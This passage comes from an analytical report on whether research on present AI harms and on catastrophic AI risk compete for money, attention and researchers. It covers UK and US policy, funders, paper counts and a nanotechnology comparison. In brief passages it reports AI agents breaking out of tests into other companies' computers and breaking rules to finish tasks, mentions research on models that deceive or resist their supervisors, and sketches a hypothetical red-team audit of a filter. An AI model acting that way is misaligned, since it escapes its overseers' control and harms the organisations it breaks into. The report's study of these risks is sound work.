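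| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| AI and biosecurity, including a new laboratory | 165 |
| AI Security Institute | 120 |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in national computer systems | 70 |
| Cyber defence using AI agents | 60 |

If fear of extinction had driven the package, more of it would probably have gone to research on whether people can control advanced AI. Only the institute's £120 million is likely to pay for that research, and the institute also studies many other subjects. The biosecurity money includes £65 million for monitoring disease and developing treatments, which would also be useful in a natural epidemic.

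Companies also influenced the package. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, more than the government is spending on the whole initiative. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, and scientists can spend them only on research that uses those companies' models.

The White House accord of September 2026 consists of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the White House said six companies had agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. An audit may find something new, but a company that hires its own auditor has considerable influence over what the auditor examines.

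On 30 November the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved closer to what the campaigners had been asking for. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for the Compact: developers would tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly; people would be able to tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in; independent experts could check the developers' work; and AI would be kept a force for good and away from bad actors. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. The Compact has produced no research yet, but if other countries agreed to it, the independent checks would require a lot.

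Burnham explained that he had talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that AI tools appeared to have helped somebody attack the work and pensions ministry's computers the week before. The institute had also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He did not mention any letter or statement.

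Campaigners may still have had a delayed influence through the institute. Without the worry about extinction in 2023, the taskforce might have remained a scheme for putting chatbots into public services, leaving nobody in government testing models closely enough to send such a warning. The institute has ties to both the campaigners and the companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser and used to work at OpenAI. Bengio, who signed the superintelligence statement, sits on its advisory board.

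### Chatbots, deepfakes and schools

Campaigns over present AI harms have mostly produced rules. In October 2024 an American mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide. Child-safety groups took up these cases and pressed for limits on what chatbots could say to children. Britain has since passed legislation to bring more chatbots under its rules on illegal content, as a minister explained in a debate published by Westminster Brief.

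In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they tested their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. Only the companies hold that information, so such an order can do more than a grant to an outside scientist. The order came about two weeks after the second lawsuit, too soon for that case to have been the main cause, though the earlier lawsuit and the publicity around it may have contributed. Lawsuits can also fund research directly. DuPont's settlement paid for the largest study of PFOA in people, and a chatbot company could agree to something similar.

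Campaigners against sexual deepfakes (faked sexual images of real people) wanted governments to ban the software that makes them. An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect in December 2026, and DSIT reports that Britain has chosen to ban them too. Neither measure was a decision about research, and the campaigners hardly needed research to make their case. When classmates circulate a fake naked picture of a woman, the harm to her is clear without a study, and a legislature can ban the apps without knowing how common that harm is.

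Research might still help to prevent the images, so the institute's priorities matter. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in the same debate that its testing before release "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images". Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The complaint is only partly fair, because the institute is not a regulator and cannot block a release. But images of adults do not fit clearly into any of its categories, since it tests for help with weapons and cyber-attacks, and its criminal misuse team began with images of children.

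School bans on AI may unintentionally affect research. New York City and Los Angeles both announced bans on student use in September 2026. Researchers can no longer watch pupils use chatbots in lessons where a ban applies, but they can compare those pupils with pupils in similar districts without a ban.

### Humanity AI

In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, Mellon and Omidyar, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, the largest new fund for the social side of AI. The MacArthur Foundation lists the funders' concerns as the arts, work, democracy, education and security.

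Some of the money has gone to the community that grew up around algorithmic bias. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes $8 million in first grants and $10 million reserved for an open competition. Nine organisations received $500,000 each, according to the business site Causeartist. They include the AI Now Institute and DAIR, a research institute Timnit Gebru founded after her work on *Gender Shades*. Another $3 million went to a civics programme.

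Only some of this is research on present AI harms. AI Now and DAIR publish research, but the fund also supports teaching people about AI, journalism and labour rights. The pledge also cannot be wholly a response to recent campaigns, because Omidyar, for example, was already funding work on AI before 2025, including the comparison of company and university papers by Strauss and colleagues.

### What the figures count

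Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year, close to the British institute's regular budget of about $88 million at the exchange rate Reuters used. But the institute spends its money on its own research and testing, while Humanity AI had announced only about $18 million in pooled grants by May 2026, some of them for other purposes.

| Programme | Amount | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
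| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | Research on misuse, control of AI, influence on people and social resilience |
| Extra for the institute, October 2026 | £120 million, period not given | Testing, research and technical standards |
| UK work on AI and jobs | £10 million a year | How AI will change employment and how to prepare |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Grants on work, democracy, education, the arts and security |
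| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion over one year | Grants of many kinds |

The last row is the largest and the least informative. The foundation that controls OpenAI promised the $1 billion in March and spoke first of using AI to find solutions to problems (Associated Press, 2026), so an unknown part of the money will have nothing to do with risk. The table leaves out the companies' own spending on safety, which is probably the largest omission. It also leaves out the university salaries that pay for much of the work on fairness, and the American centre's budget.

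The British figures also vary by source. Ministers spread the October package over security, microchips and investment in British companies, and a month later Burnham's office gave a total of £500 million for testing AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Treasury's four security items add up to £415 million. The institute's budget will rise to £96 million a year if its extra £120 million lasts four years, or to £126 million if it lasts two.

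The money also does not divide neatly between present AI harms and catastrophic AI risk. The institute's work on fraud and child abuse images addresses present harms, though a security budget pays for it. The £10 million a year for jobs is mostly for harms that have not happened yet, and few people would call them catastrophic in the sense of mass death or loss of control.

Staff are harder to count than money. The institute's hundred or so technical staff work in one place on a published list of subjects, while people who study bias, chatbots or deepfakes are scattered across universities, charities, newsrooms and regulators, and many do it part-time. The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" can't be used to count researchers on the institute's side of the comparison, because they came from AI company employees generally, including those who work on making models more capable.

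Counts of papers are even older. Strauss and colleagues found that about one in eight papers on generative AI concerned safety and reliability, but that category combines work on ordinary product failures with work on catastrophic AI risk. Their count ends in March 2025, a month after Britain renamed its institute and the same month NIST removed "AI fairness" from its partners' objectives, so it would not show a fall in fairness research caused by either decision.

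## Do present AI harms and catastrophic AI risk compete for research?

Many people who study present AI harms believe that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from their subject. Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk fear that attention to present harms does the same to theirs. Research depends on public attention, money, researchers, and regulators' time. A campaign may use up one of these without affecting the others, so competition for each needs its own evidence.

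### The two complaints

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace it to a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford, a founder of the AI Now Institute, and Ryan Calo. In 2023 Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* for focusing on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype", and *Nature*'s editors agreed that summer. A British House of Lords committee thought fears of extinction were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, though it could not rule out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

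*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, takes the complaint furthest, criticizing how safety is defined as much as how research is funded. Leading AI companies publish frameworks with thresholds at which they must act, for instance when a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Most of these frameworks have no threshold for racial discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's cover discrimination in some form. Companies build tests for the harms that have thresholds, and those tests influence which research gets funded and published. On this account, research on discrimination loses out even if no funder moves money away from it. Silva and Oduro also follow Timnit Gebru and a co-author in tracing the AI safety movement to eugenics, but their argument about thresholds does not depend on that history.

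The opposite complaint is based on the size of the possible loss. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who called the prospect of machines replacing people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". The 2024 article *Big bang, low bar* criticizes *Nature*'s editors for wanting to set catastrophic AI risk aside.

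Tegmark and Hinton ranked the risks but did not accuse anyone of taking their funds. That complaint follows from their ranking, given how public pressure works. People harmed by a chatbot or a hiring program can sue, testify and talk to reporters, but the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened cannot, so a funder who responds to pressure will spend too little on preventing it. Pancreatic cancer research was at a similar disadvantage in Washington.

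### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first complaint in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain). Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the sets would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

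The table gives the change in ratings among people who had read about existential risk, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
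| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk in both studies, even after an adjustment for the number of tests. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the last row, which narrowly missed significance after the same adjustment and was not reproduced in the larger third study. A calculation from the third study's published p-value suggests that any fall was at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

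This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs, but it is little evidence about how funders divide their budgets. A participant can give both risks a nine, whereas a funder with a fixed budget who gives more to one must give less to the other. The first two studies also asked participants to rank the risks, which is closer to the funder's choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. The participants were also members of the public who had read a handful of headlines, not officials who had spent years hearing about extinction.

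*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a 2025 commentary, goes too far in treating the result as proof that the distraction complaint is untrue. Hoes was more careful. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that her finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

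Talking about present harms may even help campaigners who fear catastrophe and want governments to restrain advanced AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not kept people engaged.

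### Money

Private donors now spend far more on catastrophic AI risk than they did in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025 and expected to allocate about $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. The bulletin's 2026 estimates for 13 funders add up to about $1.85 billion, though this counts some money twice because one funder passes it to another. Humanity AI has pledged about a twentieth of that total per year.

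The two sums are not really comparable, because the bulletin's total includes training courses, events and some biosecurity but no university salaries. Even a fair comparison would not prove that funding for catastrophic risk displaced research on present harms. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, so if it had not funded AI work, the money would probably have gone to one of the others, not to research on biased software.

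Other catastrophic risks are more likely to have lost money to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn, allocated about $29 million of its $34.33 million to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity. Best's work on disease lobbying similarly suggested that funding gains came at the expense of other federal programmes rather than rival diseases. There is also no sign that the foundations behind Humanity AI funded it by cutting research on catastrophic risk.

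Present harms and catastrophic risk are more likely to compete where scientists studying either can apply for the same money. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) points to grants from OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute that mainly went to technical work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend). It recommends that funders allow for the higher cost of research with people. A grant that pays for hundreds of automated tests may pay for only one small study of how chatbots affect teenagers, so dividing money equally would still produce unequal amounts of research.

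Public money may be shifting too. The National Science Foundation, which once funded fairness research jointly with Amazon, now runs a programme with DARPA, the American military research agency, on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work inside. Only the foundation's accounts could show whether any of the programme's money was taken from fairness research.

### Researchers

Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences based on their titles and abstracts. They counted only work on highly capable systems as safety research, which excluded general research on reliability.

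| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 |

In 2020 there were nine ethics papers for every safety paper, and by 2025 there were slightly more safety papers than ethics papers. Over the same period, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled and their share of the total grew, although their share fell at the seven technical conferences, where most AI researchers publish. Ethics research might have grown even faster if safety had not attracted so many newcomers, but we can't tell from these counts.

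The counts also fit poorly with the view that attention to present harms has crowded out research on catastrophe. Of 2,182 safety papers over the six years, only 28 were mainly about controlling a model that resists its supervisors, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacks that make models misbehave, or training models to behave well. These subjects can matter for catastrophic risk, and AI companies publish much of their safety work outside conferences, so 28 certainly understates the field's work on that risk. Still, the counts do not suggest that catastrophic scenarios have taken over academic AI research.

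How much safety research appears to address present harms depends heavily on how safety is defined. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found that much of the work addressed practical problems in current systems, with the largest group about noisy or unusual data. They had searched for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so their choice of terms explains some of that result. Silva and Oduro likewise admit that their definitions classify most research on bias as ethics. Their finding that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race is harder to attribute to definitions, although they read only titles and abstracts.

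Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration within and between the two fields. They searched the proceedings of 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for terms typical of each field, had a language model check the results, and kept 6,442 papers. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field. A chain of five co-authorships could connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels were shuffled at random.

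They also concluded that the link between the two fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. But shuffling the labels still gave 52.9 per cent, so a few well-connected authors would dominate any network of this shape. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had published work matching terms from both fields, which suggests more overlap than the headline figure does.

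Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how far 3,555 ethics and safety papers engaged with the other field. About half came from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety research. The model classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper can also score low because the other field is irrelevant to its topic, as fairness is to a paper on a robot's faulty sensors. Only 32 papers rejected the other field outright, so the quarrel between the fields is much rarer in research papers than in public debate.

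If few scientists move between AI ethics and AI safety, safety cannot have grown mainly by recruiting ethics researchers. It may still have recruited students who would have gone into ethics, and some of its funders pay people to join. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, offers grants of up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. It had made 1,276 grants of various kinds by November 2026. Data on the recipients' previous work would be better evidence about competition for researchers than any count of papers.

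### Regulators' time

Present harms and catastrophic risk must in principle compete for regulators' time, because an official who spends a month on one cannot spend that month on the other. However, this kind of competition has the least evidence. The clearest case is the British institute's narrower remit, which no longer covers bias. Ministers cited national security as the reason for the change, so it is hard to blame it on talk of extinction.

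Roytburg and Miller complain that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics ignore catastrophe. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) found that the language of safety and risk dominates OpenAI's public documents, which make little use of academics' and campaigners' ethics frameworks. Regulators who depend on companies for information may also adopt the companies' choice of subjects. Testing this would require examining how regulators' staff spend their time, which none of these studies did.

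### How far nanotechnology is a guide

In nanotechnology, research on particle toxicity gained public funding, while Drexler's far more dangerous scenario disappeared from official research without a thorough review. AI differs from nanotechnology in nearly every factor that helps explain this outcome.

| | Molecular manufacturing, to 2015 | Catastrophic AI risk, to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Foresight Institute's income was $814,135 in 2013 | Coefficient Giving gave $409 million in 2025 |
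| Scientists | Most who had an opinion thought it impossible | Leading researchers signed the 2023 extinction statement |
| Industry | A trade body asked for the official study to be dropped | Heads of leading companies signed the same statement |
| Evidence | Calculations | AI agents have broken out of tests and into other companies' computers |
| Official study | Four pages in a 2006 report | Britain's institute has tested more than 30 models |

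Catastrophic AI risk is therefore unlikely to disappear from research the way molecular manufacturing did. The break-ins show that models will break rules to finish a task and that companies can fail to contain them, but not that a model could take permanent control from people. Laboratories can study containment now, but they can study permanent loss of control only indirectly, using models much weaker than the ones people fear.

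Nanotechnology companies wanted the far-off scenario kept off the agenda, so it needed outside defenders. AI companies instead help to publicise theirs, which also has a drawback. Critics such as Bender and Hanna argue that the publicity suits the companies because it draws attention away from the harm their products already do. With AI, outsiders need to scrutinise which subjects the companies choose.

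In AI, measuring a harm has not been enough to win public money, although the nanotechnology case suggests it would be. Buolamwini and Gebru measured bias in 2018 more clearly than early toxicologists could measure the harms of nanoparticles, yet the British and American institutes both dropped the subject. Measurement helps only when some official considers the harm their responsibility.

Governments can still drop a research subject as casually as Congress dropped the study of molecular manufacturing. The United States also dropped loss of control over AI, and neither government gave evidence that the risk it had dropped was small.

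If Jones was right that the unsettled question of toxicity crowded out longer-term questions, people who worry mainly about catastrophic AI risk have their own reason to want present AI harms studied soon and properly.

### One test for two risks

Some research addresses both present harms and catastrophic risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields work on auditing, benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. For example, an outside tester could examine a filter meant to stop a chatbot from helping people make biological weapons by sending 1,000 dangerous requests and 2,000 harmless medical questions, half of them in standard American English and half in African American English.

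| Requests | Sent | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 970 |
| Harmless, standard American English | 1,000 | 20 |
| Harmless, African American English | 1,000 | 80 |

The 30 dangerous requests that got through matter for catastrophic risk. The gap between 20 and 80 is a present harm, because the filter refuses medical information to one group four times as often as to another. The company might correct the gap by loosening the filter, which would let more dangerous requests through, or by retraining it on more varied speech. To choose sensibly, it needs to know both how many dangerous requests get through and how often the filter refuses each group.

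The figures are invented, but Silva and Oduro cite studies from 2020 onwards in which filters for abusive language, and training meant to make models behave better, harmed minority users, especially speakers of African American English. Few researchers seem to look at both risks together. None of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh credited with bridging the fields dealt with resistance to attack, and only 0.4 per cent of Silva and Oduro's safety papers audited a system. Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark that a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to get round its rules and treated groups equally. Incident reporting could also serve both aims if companies had to report wrongful refusals as well as break-ins.

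Other work addresses only one of the two concerns. Research on recourse, for example, studies how people denied a loan by software can find out why and challenge the decision. Silva and Oduro counted 70 such papers. This research matters to loan applicants, but it doesn't show whether an advanced model would evade its supervisors. Research on controlling a model that is trying to deceive its supervisors, in turn, doesn't help loan applicants. A funder with a fixed budget does have to choose between projects like these.

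### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think both sides have neglected resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand AI's effects. They call it "the most neglected component today". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences in which aligning the models is only one part.

Much resilience research would help reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A power company that can run its network with the AI switched off is better protected against ordinary software faults, attackers, and models that have stopped following instructions.

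People who expect a superintelligence will object that no power company could defend itself against one. Kapoor and colleagues call that view technological determinism and reply that organisations, laws and habits will slow AI's effects more than its enthusiasts and some of its critics expect. The disagreement affects budgets, because anyone who thinks defences will fail against the worst systems will want the money spent on the systems themselves.

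Kapoor and colleagues called resilience neglected while announcing a research organisation that will study it, so they have an interest in the claim. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was completing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, and the largest security item in Britain's October package was for biosecurity. Much of this money is for work on disease and computer security, however, so their claim is stronger for schools, courts and the labour market.

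### Safeguards for a funder

A funder that covers both subjects could reserve a share of its budget for each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did something like this in 2026, when it divided its main round into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. It recommended $8.02 million through the Fairness track, out of a total of $63.13 million. But it recommended $31.22 million through the Freedom track, after expecting $2 to $4 million, so separate tracks do not guarantee a subject's share unless the funder also fixes their size.

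The objection to reserving a fixed share of funding is that applicants and officials will relabel their work to fit, as American agencies did with nanotechnology. A fixed share may also force a funder to support weak proposals in a poor year, though letting unspent money roll over would make this less likely. Checking a sample of projects, as GAO did, would expose relabelling, but only after the money had been spent.

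A funder could also publish a list of good questions that it has decided not to fund, so that other foundations could act on this undone science. Coefficient Giving already publishes a list of organisations it would like people to start, under a scheme called Project Tailwind, and automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic AI risk. That is reasonable for a donor with a chosen subject, but the list doesn't show other donors what Coefficient Giving has turned away.

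Such lists have a poor record, however. EPA's list of thirteen urgent chemicals hardly changed what scientists published. A list without funding may achieve just as little unless campaigners take it up, as the Environmental Defense Fund did with the gap in chemical testing. Some questions are also dangerous to publish. A funder would have to withhold those about making biological weapons, and outsiders could not easily check whether it was withholding others because they were inconvenient.

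The nanotechnology case most directly supports requiring an outside review before a funder drops a subject. The reviewers would set out the evidence and what would justify reopening the question. GiveWell's small review of molecular manufacturing suggests this need not be expensive. Under such a rule, the British and US governments would have had to justify in writing what they dropped.

Funders would object that every researcher with a grant at stake would demand a review, and that old subjects would keep their funding while new ones waited. The EU's 90-day feeding trials survived in much this way because the Commission missed its deadline for reviewing them. A funder could avoid this by letting its decision to drop a subject take effect if the reviewers had not reported within, say, six months. But then a funder could get rid of a subject by choosing slow reviewers.
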